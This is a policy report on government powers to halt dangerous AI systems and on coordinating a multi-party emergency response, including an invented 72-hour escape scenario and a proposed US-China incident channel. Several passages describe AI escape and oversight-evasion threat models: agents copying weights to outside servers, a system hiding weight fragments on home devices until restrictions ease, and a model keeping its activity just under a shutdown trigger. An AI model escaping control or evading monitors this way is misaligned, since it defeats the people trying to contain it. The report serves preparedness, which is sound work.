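The Justice Department has used this route against runaway software. In April 2011 a court in Connecticut let it take over the servers that controlled Coreflood, a network of infected computers, and send those computers a command to stop. The malware was plainly criminal, but a company that is only training a risky model may have broken no law. The July attack on Hugging Face would have been easier to take to court, because hacking is illegal, but California did not ask for an injunction against OpenAI until November.

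Cutting the electricity would not avoid these problems. Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* that neither federal nor state officials could lawfully cut an escaped system's power fast enough, and that unless companies act voluntarily, the realistic route is through the courts. In two recent events, backup power kept data centres running after they lost their grid connection.

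The administration also has informal influence over what companies release. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, describes its unpublished AI framework as a "de facto" licensing system and says outsiders do not know which models it covers. Heath (2026), in *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State*, criticises Trump's executive order on AI for relying on broad discretion and seeking to avoid ordinary rulemaking and accountability. A company that needs federal contracts and export licences might obey a telephone call sooner than a court order. But the company would have no written decision to appeal, and nobody else could examine the evidence.

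### The European Union and Britain

The European Commission's powers over general-purpose models began on 2 August 2026. Under Article 93 of the AI Act, the Commission may ask a developer to reduce a serious risk, or to restrict sales of a model, withdraw it or recall it. These are formally requests, but the Commission can fine a developer that ignores one. Before requesting measures against a systemic risk, it must evaluate the model and find a "serious and substantiated concern".

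The company normally gets at least ten working days to respond, though the Commission can skip this step in an emergency. The company can then challenge the decision in the EU's General Court, but the decision stands unless the court suspends it. These powers apply only to models on the European market, so the Commission could stop a company from selling a model in France but not from training the next one in Texas.

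Britain has no general AI law, and its AI Security Institute tests models but has no power to block them. To order a halt, ministers would have to rely on the Civil Contingencies Act 2004. If an emergency threatens serious damage to human welfare, which includes disruption of energy supplies or communications, they can make regulations that prohibit specified activities. The emergency can be under way or about to start, and it can be abroad. Ministers must believe that the regulations are urgently needed and that existing laws might not work in time.

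Regulations made this way could close a British data centre the same day. They lapse after seven days unless both houses of Parliament approve them, and after 30 days in any case, though ministers can make new ones. Courts can also strike them down. A swarm of AI agents attacking banks would clearly qualify as an emergency. Using the Act against a training run that might produce a dangerous model in three months would be doubtful. Ministers did not use these powers even during the COVID-19 pandemic. Ministers could also ask the High Court for an urgent injunction, but, as in the United States, they would need a legal claim against the company.

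### China's emergency system

China treats an AI emergency as one more kind of disaster. Zhang and colleagues explain that the country's Emergency Response Law divides emergency response into four phases: preparing, watching for warning signs, containing the harm, and rebuilding. In February 2025, a new national emergency plan listed AI security incidents beside earthquakes and infectious diseases. Guidelines issued that September sort generative AI incidents into ten categories and four levels of severity, and set out what providers should do in each phase.

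The power to order a halt comes mainly from the general law. Once an emergency has begun, governments at several levels can restrict the use of equipment, close premises and suspend business activities that might make the harm worse, all without a judge's approval. A company can ask for a review or sue afterwards, but the order normally stays in force in the meantime. Chinese authorities have also used emergency powers over communications, cutting most of Xinjiang off from the internet for about ten months after riots in July 2009.

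Chinese regulators quickly restricted the use of the AI agent OpenClaw at state-owned enterprises and government agencies when it spread through companies and local governments in early 2026. They cited data security, and the national computer emergency team warned that the agent might delete emails and important business data by mistake. These restrictions were much easier to impose than a halt at a frontier developer would be, because the government was mostly telling its own organisations what software to use.

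Zhang and colleagues consider China's pre-emergency safeguards underdeveloped. Existing rules mostly concern harmful content and ordinary security. The main regulation on generative AI covers services offered to the public, so a company can train a model for internal use without passing the assessment required for public services. Zhang and colleagues want regulators to require developers to test for catastrophic risks and decide in advance what to do at each capability threshold. Without such tests, officials may not know that they should close a data centre, even though they can do so within hours.

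### One model, four countries

A model can easily be spread across several countries, beyond the reach of any single order. For example, a Chinese company could train a model on rented chips in Britain, serve customers from data centres in Britain, Germany and the United States, and keep a copy of the weights at its headquarters in China.

| Who gives the order | What has to stop | What can continue |
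|---|---|---|
| British ministers | Training and serving at British sites | Serving from Germany and the United States |
| European Commission | Offering the model in the EU | Training in Britain and serving customers elsewhere |
| US president, under the economic powers act | American companies' dealings with the owner, including renting it servers | British and German sites that do not depend on American companies |
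| Chinese government | Everything the company controls, in all four countries | Copies that other people hold |

The Chinese order reaches furthest because it binds the people who have the passwords. If Beijing refused to act, the other governments would need three orders, each based on a different kind of evidence. Those orders would shut down the customer service and the British training run, but the company could start again from its copy in China.

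If the owner were American, it would no longer be clear that the president could use the economic powers act. But an American court could order the company to stop the model everywhere, because a court with authority over a company can tell it what to do abroad. The owner's home country therefore matters more than the location of the chips, as long as the owner still controls the model.

### Why nobody can recall released weights

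The owner loses that control when it publishes the weights. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up one terabyte and fits on a portable hard drive. Anyone who has downloaded it can run it without contacting the developer, so the developer cannot shut it down. Hugging Face's investigators relied on this in July when they ran a Chinese open-weight model on their own computers.

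Releasing a model's weights can be irreversible, even if only a limited group receives them. In February 2023 Meta offered the weights of its LLaMA model to approved researchers, and about a week later somebody posted them on a file-sharing network. Meta asked websites to remove copies, but could not delete those already on people's computers. The European Commission can order a "recall" of an open model, but in practice that would mean removing it from download sites and asking cloud companies not to run it.

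An order to halt an open-weight model after its release would still have some effect, because large models need expensive hardware. Just holding a one-terabyte model in memory takes 13 H100s, which cost about $390,000 at $30,000 each. Most private individuals would have to rent, and cloud companies could refuse them. But a criminal group or a medium-sized company could afford its own machines, and compressed versions need fewer chips, so a halt is dependable only if it comes before the weights are released.

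### Proposals to fill the gap

Several proposals would create a power made for the purpose.

| Proposal | Who could act | What they could stop |
|---|---|---|
| Amodei's essay, June 2026 | Federal government | Release of a model |
| Bill in Congress, July 2026 | Department of Homeland Security | AI systems capable of "catastrophic harm" |
| California's AB 1, December 2026 | State Office of Emergency Services | Training, use or release of a model |
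| California's SB 27, December 2026 | State Office of Emergency Services | Part of a company's AI research, and internal use of new models |

Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, compares frontier models to aircraft. An outside body would test each model above a compute threshold for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that speeds up the other three. If the risk was unacceptable, the government could block or reverse the release. He would limit this power to those four dangers and add protections against political favouritism. His proposal would have done little in July, because OpenAI never meant to release the model that did most of the damage. His five November principles add speed limits on recursive self-improvement, but none is an emergency order.

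The bill in Congress has support from both parties. Law360's *Proposed AI Bill Lets DHS Hit 'Kill Switch' On Risky Systems* reports that the bill's sponsors cited the attack on Hugging Face.

California has moved fastest. In 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, which included a duty to keep a way of shutting a model down, and SB 53 contains no such duty. Newsom has since changed his position. In November an official report recommended letting the state order an immediate shutdown and requiring companies to have verified procedures for carrying it out, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026).

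Legislators introduced AB 1 and SB 27 on 7 December. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act* (2026) explains that AB 1 would let the emergency office issue orders to contain a critical safety incident or to disclose information about one. Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026) adds that the office could suspend training, use or release. The bill would also lower the compute threshold to 10²⁵ FLOP and put state-assigned evaluators inside developers that spend more than $100 million a year on frontier research. Those evaluators could supply the evidence for an order. The office would need them, since in August one of its officials judged that the July attack did not even qualify for a report.

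SB 27 is mainly a tool for pacing. It would cap the share of compute that the largest developers devote to frontier research, and make them wait before using a new model in that research. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing SB 27*, report that both rules would start on 1 April 2027, and that from July the emergency office could limit progress in other ways. They support the bill and advised one of its sponsors. On a quite optimistic estimate, they think it could gain a year or so. The bill does not yet specify the size of the cap or the length of the wait.

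Lifland and colleagues mainly object that the rules exempt models trained with less than 10²⁵ FLOP. A company could use a new model below that threshold for research, and that model might be better than the older, larger models the rules allow because training methods are improving so fast. Enforcement would also start late, because independent checks of companies' compute reports would begin only in October 2028.

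Another weakness of capping the share of compute used for research and training is that the permitted amount rises with the total. OpenAI used about half its compute for these purposes in 2025. Under a 40% cap, it could keep the same amount of compute on research and training by increasing its total by a quarter and using the new chips to serve customers. At its growth rate from 2023 to 2025, that would take about two months. A cap on the absolute amount would avoid this problem but would need regular revision.

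Mowshowitz (2026), in *RTFB*, supports both bills. He says he would not have endorsed a bill like SB 27 a year earlier because he feared officials would apply it badly or too aggressively. He now considers that risk worth taking because runaway self-improvement could be less than a year away.

### Whether Washington can overrule California

In December 2025 Trump signed an executive order aimed at replacing state AI rules with a national framework. Zhang and colleagues note that the federal government generally needs an act of Congress to override state AI laws, so the order by itself would not stop AB 1 or SB 27. The administration could still challenge them in court, for example by arguing that California was regulating business in other states.

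Congress could override these state powers. Newsweek describes a bipartisan draft of a Great American AI Act, which would suspend for three years state and local laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models. If it passed in mid-2027, California could not use much of AB 1 or SB 27 until mid-2030. Suits under general laws, such as California's case against OpenAI, would be more likely to survive because those laws do not single out AI. Emergency response would suffer most if Congress suspended the state powers without creating a federal one.

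### Abuse and error

Officials who can halt a model can also threaten a halt to win other concessions from its developer. In February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic give up safeguards that limited how its models could be used, according to Bloomberg Law's *The Cold War Era Law at the Center of Hegseth’s Anthropic Threat* (2026). A future official with broad power to order halts could make the same demand and suspend the company's products until it agreed.

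Frazier (2026), in *The Emergency Need to Limit Emergency Powers*, warns that fear of AI could make it normal for officials to invoke emergency powers before any emergency occurs. Grabow (2026), in *The Defense Production Act*, shows that this has happened before, as presidents of both parties turned a law for wartime production into a general tool of economic intervention. Both wrote for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank. Their concern is a good reason to define the power to order a halt narrowly, but a weak reason to have no such power. Without a suitable law, a president who faces a real AI emergency will probably stretch one that has no limits designed for AI.

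Officials will also make honest mistakes. The longer a halt lasts, the more evidence they should need to order it. Suppose a halt costs $100 million a day and would prevent a $30 billion disaster if the danger is real. A three-day halt costs $300 million, so it is worth ordering when the chance of disaster is above 1%. A 90-day halt costs $9 billion, so it is worth ordering only when the chance is above 30%. Officials should therefore be able to order a short halt on weak evidence, but most such halts would be false alarms, so the law has to make them end quickly.

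The US Securities and Exchange Commission has a similar power to suspend trading in a share for up to ten business days without a hearing. In the 1970s it kept one company's shares suspended for more than a year by issuing one ten-day order after another, until the Supreme Court ruled in 1978 that it could not keep renewing an order on the same facts. An AI law should explicitly rule out such repeated renewals from the start.

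Aviation, which Amodei uses as a comparison, offers a model for appeals. When the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) suspends an operator's certificate in an emergency, the order takes effect immediately. The operator has 48 hours to dispute that there is an emergency. A separate board must rule on that dispute within five days and on the whole case within 60 days.

Aviation also shows that a regulator can wait too long. After the second fatal crash of a Boeing 737 MAX, on 10 March 2019, China grounded the aircraft the next day and the European Union the day after that. The FAA, which had certified the aircraft, waited until 13 March. An AI developer's home government may be similarly reluctant to stop its own company, which is a good reason for other countries to have their own power to order a halt.

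California's legislature begins work in earnest on 4 January 2027, according to White's *California state lawmakers introduce 2027 AI safety bills*. Newsom leaves office the same day, so his successor will decide whether to sign AB 1 and SB 27. State laws normally take effect the following January, so to meet SB 27's April start date, legislators would have to pass it as an urgency measure, which takes a two-thirds vote in both houses. The new Congress meets on 3 January and can consider both a federal power to order a halt and the suspension of state laws.

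## Carrying out a joint emergency response

If officials have the power to halt a dangerous AI system and decide to halt it, someone still has to find every copy, switch the copies off without cutting off a hospital that relies on them, and judge when it is safe to restart. Several companies and probably more than one government would have to do this work, and they have not agreed on how to divide it.

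### The seven steps

A joint response involves seven steps, though responders would often work on several of them at once.

| Step | What the responders have to decide | Who is best placed to lead |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Is this serious enough to activate the plan? | Whoever notices first, usually the developer |
| Convening | Who joins the call, and who chairs it? | Government |
| Shared assessment | What is the system doing, where is it running, and did anybody direct it? | Developer, using cloud providers' records |
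| Containment | What should go off, and in what order? | Cloud providers and chip owners |
| Communication | What do customers, other countries and the public need to know? | Governments |
| Recovery | Are any copies left, and which services come back first? | Cloud providers and infrastructure operators |
| Resumption | May the developer run the model again? | Somebody other than the developer |

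The first step, deciding when to start an emergency response, is the least settled. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), a study for the American research organisation RAND, found no clear thresholds for when a loss of control should trigger one. Legislators have not set any since. The SAFE AI Act, which three members of the US House of Representatives outlined in November 2026, would let officials stop models that pose a "serious and immediate danger". The summaries of the act do not specify what evidence would meet that standard, according to Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers*.

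Staff can apply a trigger more easily if it describes something they can observe, such as a model copying its weights to a machine outside the company's control, or agents still running half an hour after an order to stop. An on-call engineer can recognise either event without predicting how serious the incident will become.

No single party can carry out all seven steps. The developer knows the model best and can cancel its passwords, but cannot see what is running on other people's servers. A cloud provider can see which accounts are using thousands of chips and suspend those accounts within minutes, but it usually can't tell which model a customer is running. When a cloud provider leases its chips, the building's owner may be the only one who can disconnect the cables or the power. Governments can share intelligence, call other governments and protect essential services, but employ few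 people who could diagnose a frontier model.

### From restricting access to cutting the power

In *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, Gruetzemacher (2026) sorts containment measures into three classes by how much infrastructure they disrupt. The main options fit these classes roughly as follows.

| Class | Measure | Who carries it out | Side effects | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
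| 0 | Restrict access by blocking some users or tools | Developer | Some customers lose features | Copies on other companies' servers |
| 0 | Suspend the model | Developer and its cloud providers | All the model's customers lose service | Copies on other companies' servers |
| 0 | Suspend accounts or isolate one data centre | Cloud provider or chip owner | Other customers in the building lose service | Copies in other buildings |
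| 1 | Suspend compute across a region, or cut networks | Many companies, coordinated by governments | Banks, hospitals and shops lose systems they rely on | Private and foreign machines |
| 2 | Cut power and stop factories | Grid and plant operators | Food, water and medical care fail, and people die | Sites with generators, and copies stored on idle devices |

Responders would like to start with the mildest measure, but an escaped system may spread while they wait to see if it works. A system that started with 100 chips and doubled that number every six hours would have 1,600 chips after one day, 25,600 after two and about 410,000 after three. On the first day, a cloud provider might end the incident by suspending a few accounts. By the end of the third, the system would hold about 2% of the world's AI compute, and governments would be considering class 1.

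Gruetzemacher proposes different responses for accidents and for systems that resist control. An accident might involve many AI agents setting one another off faster than people can intervene, so automatic circuit breakers should separate the agents and reset quickly. If a system resists control, people should authorise each step, with more senior officials approving harsher measures, and keep the measures in place until they have verified that the threat is gone. This approach is sensible in theory, but responders may not know which kind of incident they face. The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face showed signs of both.

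Gruetzemacher also wants circuit breakers to disconnect the system by default if anything compromises them. This would protect better against a rogue AI, but a saboteur could shut down a data centre by damaging its breaker.

Containing an AI system does not get rid of it. Gruetzemacher describes how a system could hide pieces of its weights on many home devices, along with a small program that monitors the news and reassembles the pieces once governments relax their restrictions. Responders would therefore have to neutralise the threat before restoring services, and restart data centres in a restricted "safe mode" while they check that it is gone.

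The tools for such a search are still hypothetical. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) considers specialised AI, a global internet shutdown and a high-altitude electromagnetic pulse, which would damage electronics over a wide area. One kind of specialised AI would hunt the rogue system, and another would compete with the rogue system for computing resources. Gruetzemacher thinks a hunter AI would probably need as much freedom as its target, so responders might have to contain both.

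Gruetzemacher argues that officials will also be more willing to order a drastic shutdown if they know that food, medicine and electricity will remain available. Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, warns that damaging AI incidents may become persistent, in which case backup systems would be useful more than once.

Restoring ordinary cloud services and restarting the model are separate decisions. A cloud provider can restore services one building at a time, once each has passed its checks. The developer should not run the model again until an independent party has confirmed that the original fault is gone. Evaluators embedded at the developer are the obvious choice because they already know its systems.

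### What RAND's exercises found

RAND has rehearsed the first days of AI crises 52 times in about a year, using nine scenarios, according to Girven. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on four runs, beginning in spring 2025, of one scenario. The 50 participants were 17 current or former US officials and 33 analysts. For two hours, they played the president's senior national security advisers. In the first half, a cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems has killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knows who is responsible. In the second half, set a week later, the players learn that AI agents outside anyone's control carried out the attack and are taking over factories.

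The players preferred different, incompatible responses depending on who they thought was responsible. They wanted to prepare for a move against Taiwan if China had attacked, but they needed China's immediate help to lock down networks if AI agents had escaped. They therefore looked for measures worth taking in either case, such as strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure, isolating data centres that might be compromised, and planning how to disable dangerous robots and vehicles. A joint procedure could begin with these measures while investigators work out the cause.

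Players in all four runs doubted that the United States could shut down selected systems. They did not know which ones were vulnerable, and they would have needed the cooperation of many companies, some foreign. One group realised that the agents had probably compromised the telephone and data networks it planned to use to coordinate the response. In two runs, players disagreed about what to tell the public. Some thought civilians might have to destroy dangerous machines themselves, while others feared that civilians would wreck equipment needed for the recovery.

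A two-hour discussion can reveal gaps in a plan but can't show that the plan works. The players were officials and analysts, so the exercise didn't test whether a cloud provider would respond. The needs also vary with the emergency. *Infinite Potential* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026), which describes a second exercise, about AI and biological threats, lists disease surveillance and early warning among the main needs.

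### Why companies underinvest in response

*The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) argues that developers' safety policies concentrate on preventing harm and neglect how companies would respond together if prevention failed. For example, the policies set internal triggers for dangerous capabilities, but none for a model that copies itself out of the company and then fails to improve itself. If this happened, developers, cloud providers and officials would be discussing it for the first time, without knowing how the others make decisions.

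Mengesha's explanation is that a company pays the whole cost of preparing but gets only a small part of the benefit. Suppose a standby team costs a company $20 million a year and reduces the expected damage from AI incidents by $100 million a year, of which only $10 million would have fallen on the company. The benefit to society is five times the team's cost, but the company loses $10 million a year by employing it.

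Written triggers also limit managers' freedom to decide later, and they show regulators and competitors which trade-offs the company is willing to make. Managers are more comfortable with a vague plan because a trigger can be too sensitive and cause false alarms, or not sensitive enough and let harm build up.

Uncertainty about other companies makes this worse. Mengesha cites experiments in which players had to jointly contribute enough money to avoid a climate catastrophe. When they did not know how much was needed, cooperation collapsed, even among players who preferred to cooperate.

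Mengesha's remedy is a Scenario Response Registry. A public authority would publish a set of scenarios, and developers, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and government agencies would file "if-then" plans for each one. Each plan would state the threshold for acting, the action and the resources set aside for it. For example, a developer might plan to confirm an escape publicly once its cloud provider has suspended the accounts involved, while the provider plans to suspend the accounts once the developer has publicly confirmed the escape. Each plan is reasonable by itself, but anyone comparing them would notice that together they leave both companies waiting.

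Filing a plan takes little effort, so Mengesha suggests rewards and penalties. Companies with good plans could get government contracts or access to public compute. Companies could also post bonds that they would lose if they failed to act when their trigger was met. Mengesha concedes that some would still file plans they cannot carry out or mistake filing for being ready, and that rivals have reasons to hide their weaknesses. But Mengesha argues that even a partial exchange reduces uncertainty, and that one country or a few companies can start without waiting for the rest.

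That reply is convincing for plans that conflict by accident, but less so for expensive actions such as cutting off service to paying customers, because a company will look for reasons to believe that its trigger has not been met. Exchanging plans would not solve that problem. A bond might, but someone independent would have to decide whether the trigger had occurred.

The companies' own rehearsals fit Mengesha's account. *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt* (Curi, 2026) reports that executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers have privately been planning for the political reaction to a catastrophe, most likely a large cyberattack. The planning focuses mainly on educating members of Congress. A company gets most of the benefit of that work itself, while most of the benefit of practising a joint shutdown would go to others. OpenAI told Curi that its exercises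 cover a range of scenarios, none of which it treats as inevitable.

### Automatic halts on stock exchanges

Gruetzemacher offers stock-market circuit breakers as a model but gives no numbers for an AI version. American exchanges normally pause all share trading for 15 minutes when the S&P 500 index falls 7% below the previous day's close, and again at 13%. A fall of 20% ends trading for the day. The 7% halt took effect on four days in March 2020 as the pandemic spread, and trading resumed each time. Traders knew in advance how large a fall would trigger a halt, who would have to stop and for how long.

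China introduced its own stock-market circuit breaker in January 2016, with a 15-minute pause after a 5% move and closure for the day after a 7% move. On 4 January, the rule's first trading day, the market paused, reopened and fell to the 7% limit within minutes. On 7 January it closed for the day within half an hour of opening, and regulators suspended the rule that evening. Because the thresholds were so close together, investors had good reason to sell quickly after the first pause, before a second halt stopped them from trading. A known threshold for AI could cause a similar rush, with developers hurrying to finish training runs or customers moving their work to clouds that were still open.

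Stock exchanges also have a single public index to watch, and AI has nothing comparable. An AI model with access to the trigger level might keep its activity just below it, whereas a falling market does not deliberately stop short of its 7% trigger. Automatic halts are therefore better suited to narrow signals inside one data centre, such as a sudden surge in messages between agents, and people should decide how to respond to anything wider.

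### A rescue that worked and a plan that nobody used

Long-Term Capital Management, an American hedge fund, lost more than $4 billion in 1998. Its collapse would have forced its creditors to sell huge investments all at once. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York called the largest creditors together, and 14 firms agreed on 23 September to put about $3.6 billion into the fund. The Fed contributed no money and could not compel anyone to join, and Bear Stearns, one of the banks it approached, refused.

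The rescue succeeded largely because each firm expected to lose heavily if the fund failed and trusted the Fed to bring them together. A government could call AI companies together in the same way, but their interests might not align as well. A developer's rivals might gain customers if its model escaped. They would have a strong reason to help only if the agents attacked them too, or if they feared governments would shut down the whole industry.

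After Lehman Brothers collapsed in 2008, bank regulators tried to rely less on improvisation. They required the largest banks to have resolution plans, which set out how authorities could restructure or wind up a failing bank across borders. Under the plan for Credit Suisse, Swiss authorities would have made shareholders and bondholders absorb the losses and turned some of the bank's debt into new capital. Swiss, American and British regulators had prepared for this together for years.

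When customers rushed to withdraw their money from Credit Suisse in March 2023, the Swiss government set aside the plan prepared for the bank's failure. Over a weekend it arranged a sale to UBS and used an emergency decree to avoid a shareholder vote. The finance minister, Karin Keller-Sutter, said that following the plan would probably have caused an international financial crisis. The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates national regulators, later concluded that the plan had been a workable alternative and that preparing it had helped regulators cooperate. Improvising also exposed the Swiss regulator to legal challenges, and in 2025 a Swiss court ruled that it had acted unlawfully when it wiped out about 16 billion francs of the bank's bonds. The regulator appealed the ruling.

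Officials in an AI emergency could easily do the same if their only plan was drastic and untested. They would need several options of different severity, and practice carrying out at least the milder ones.

### Would a crisis bring governments together?

Writing for Chatham House, a foreign-policy institute in London, Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) argue in *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* that rapid progress on global rules may become possible only once a crisis makes the harm from doing nothing too great to ignore. The Chernobyl disaster of 1986 led to international agreements on nuclear safety, and the financial crisis of 2007–08 led to the Financial Stability Board and stricter capital rules for banks. Wilkinson and colleagues do not want a crisis, but they want governments to be ready to use one.

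Their proposed tools include:

- draft treaties that governments can adopt quickly, with agreed "red lines"
- a formal crisis role for national AI safety institutes
- emergency powers with triggers set in advance
- circuit breakers and off switches built into AI systems
- back channels between governments, and rapid-response teams of experts from allied countries
- joint investigations that establish publicly what caused the crisis.

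The first of these has a precedent. American officials drafted an amendment to the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer, years before other countries were ready to accept it. When opinion shifted, governments were able to agree on it relatively quickly, in Kigali in 2016.

But crises can also divide states, as Wilkinson and colleagues show with COVID-19. The pandemic caused an estimated 19 to 36 million excess deaths, yet governments mostly improvised their own responses, competed for vaccines and argued over where the virus came from. The financial crisis, by contrast, hit all the major economies at once, experts understood how it was spreading, and central banks already had the authority to act.

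An AI emergency could well resemble the pandemic more closely. In RAND's scenario, the government spends the first week not knowing whether China, terrorists or an AI system is responsible. The developer would probably be American, so Beijing would have somebody to blame, as Washington would if the developer were Chinese.

The response to the WannaCry attack of May 2017 is more encouraging. The malicious software locked files for ransom and within a day infected more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries, including many in English hospitals. Company experts and Britain's new cyber security centre shared information informally, and an independent researcher stopped the spread by registering a web address. The attack led to very little international governance, however. Engineers may therefore cooperate across borders within hours even if their governments never agree on a treaty. Of Chatham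 House's proposals, joint investigation looks the most useful in an emergency, because a dispute over the cause would delay nearly everything else.

### An invented 72 hours

The illustrative incident below takes place under the rules of December 2026. Alder is an American developer, and Birch is an American cloud provider. Cedar owns a data centre in Texas with 100,000 chips, which it leases to Birch. Dogwood is a Chinese cloud provider. The governments are those of the United States and China.

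| Hour | What happens | What nobody has the duty or means to do |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | At 2 a.m. on a Saturday, Alder sees test agents copying the model's weights to outside servers, and stops the test | No American law makes Alder warn anyone that day |
| 4 | Alder traces some copies to Birch and calls its help desk | Birch has no duty to keep an emergency contact or to act on Alder's word |
| 9 | Birch suspends 40 accounts and suspects others | Birch has no reliable means of telling which model a customer is running |
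| 15 | Agents disable pumps at a water company. Cedar cuts off its building at Birch's request, and two hospitals lose their records | Nobody had to list the essential services that depend on the building, and no federal official clearly had the power to order the shutdown |
| 20 | Alder reports to California, within the 24-hour limit for danger to life | The state office need not pass the report to Washington and cannot order containment |
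| 26 | Federal agencies meet Alder, Birch and Cedar, whose accounts conflict | No agency has the duty to produce a single assessment of an AI emergency |
| 33 | Birch finds copies communicating with Dogwood's servers, and Washington contacts Beijing | The governments have no agreed form of evidence, and Alder need not share the details that would help Dogwood find the copies |
| 40 | Beijing orders Dogwood to switch off 3,000 chips | Washington has no means of confirming that Dogwood did so |
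| 52 | The attacks stop. Washington calls them an accident, and Beijing blames American negligence | Neither government has a duty to investigate jointly |
| 72 | Birch wants to reopen the Texas building | Nobody has the duty to search for remaining copies or the authority to certify that restarting is safe |

The meeting at hour 26 could build on a 2016 presidential directive, which lets federal agencies form a joint group for a major cyberattack and bring in the affected companies. But the directive does not authorize the group to decide when a model may run again or to order a company to switch off its chips.

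Birch would also face financial pressure at hour 72. If each chip rents for $2 an hour, 57 hours without the Texas building cost Birch $11.4 million in rent while its competitors stayed open. This is small compared with the damage a live copy could do. A government or an industry fund could promise in advance to compensate companies for such shutdowns, giving them less reason to delay one or end it early.

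Companies could close several of the early gaps without a new law. They could exchange emergency contacts, list the essential services in each data centre, and write contracts that let a cloud provider suspend accounts when a developer warns it of a problem. The White House Accord's signatories could include these measures in their plans for technical controls, due on 31 December, though that would leave out Microsoft and Amazon.

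Governments will need to close the later gaps. California's legislature could settle who orders containment and who certifies a restart when it takes up AB 1 in January 2027. The United States and China could agree on a standard form of evidence without agreeing on any limit to AI. One developer and one cloud provider could hold an unannounced weekend drill early in 2027 to test whether the steps from hour 0 to hour 9 take nine hours in practice.

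## Warning another country

AI agents that escape from an American company could reach Chinese servers within minutes, and Chinese officials would have to judge whether it was an accident or an attack. On 25 September 2026, the American and Chinese governments agreed to set up a channel for such incidents. By early December, neither had said publicly who would answer a message or what would justify sending one.

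### What the two governments agreed

The idea began with trade diplomacy. When Trump visited Beijing in May, he and Xi Jinping agreed that their governments should talk about AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng discussed it at trade talks in New York on 20 September. The Americans proposed an alert system there for AI incidents that threaten national security, as Stan (2026) reports in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*.

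*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the nearly identical statements that the two governments issued after Xi's state visit to Washington. Both announce a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits" and a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents, but neither defines an incident. The White House used "super intelligence", its name for all AI, and said both leaders had agreed to use the term, but the Chinese statement kept "AI". The White House promised the next exchange "by" November, where China's statement says "in".

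In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said the dialogue should guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", as reported in The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also expected the two sides to compare methods for testing models before release and for keeping people in command of them. China's public summary mentioned neither topic. Each government would use the channel to quickly tell the other about a serious incident involving its own models, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). As described, this requires the country whose model is at fault to report the incident first, which is a problem if it doesn't yet know about it.

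### What happened in November

Trump and Xi met for about an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), Trump told NBC afterwards that they had talked about superintelligence and thought it good to have "at least minimum guardrails", but that "we didn't get into the definition". The Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), reports that Xi called for closer coordination against AI safety risks and for keeping AI under human control, but does not mention the channel.

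Neither government appears to have announced a separate session of the dialogue, though officials may have met privately. On the public record, the November exchange was part of an hour-long conversation between the two presidents and settled nothing about how the channel would work. In October, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson would not say when the dialogue would meet or whether senior officials would attend. She referred the reporter to the responsible department without naming it, according to 华尔街见闻's *中美人工智能对话机制首次会议将何时举行*.

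The two governments also want different things from the dialogue. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, warned that the dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", while China wants the United Nations at the centre of AI governance. A warning channel fits both positions because it does not require either side to accept a limit on what it builds.

### Which events deserve a message

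The United States and the Soviet Union faced a similar problem of definition in 1971. In an agreement on reducing the risk of nuclear war, each promised to notify the other immediately of any accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident involving a possible nuclear detonation that could lead to war. They also promised to report signs of interference with their missile-warning systems. Because the agreement covers unexplained incidents, a government must report one even before it understands what has happened.

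An AI version could list events that a duty officer can recognise:

- agents from one country are running without permission on computers in the other
- a model's weights have escaped or been stolen and have probably crossed the border
- an AI system of unknown origin is disrupting essential services
- one government is about to do something in response that the other could mistake for an attack, such as cutting off thousands of foreign cloud accounts.

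None of these depends on the number of deaths or the size of financial losses, so officials would not have to wait for the damage before sending a warning. The drawback is that they would send many trivial messages. If five American developers each lost control of agents 80 times a year, which is about the total number of cases OpenAI has acknowledged, and every case crossed into China, the American side would send 400 messages a year. A small office could handle that volume, which is slightly more than one message a day.

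The nuclear industry has found that a vague trigger for warning other countries is easy to evade. The Chernobyl reactor exploded early on 26 April 1986, but Moscow said nothing publicly until the evening of 28 April, after workers at a Swedish power station had set off radiation alarms and Swedish diplomats had asked questions. Five months later governments adopted the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident, which requires a country to notify others "forthwith", directly or through the IAEA, if an accident may release radiation that matters for safety beyond its borders.

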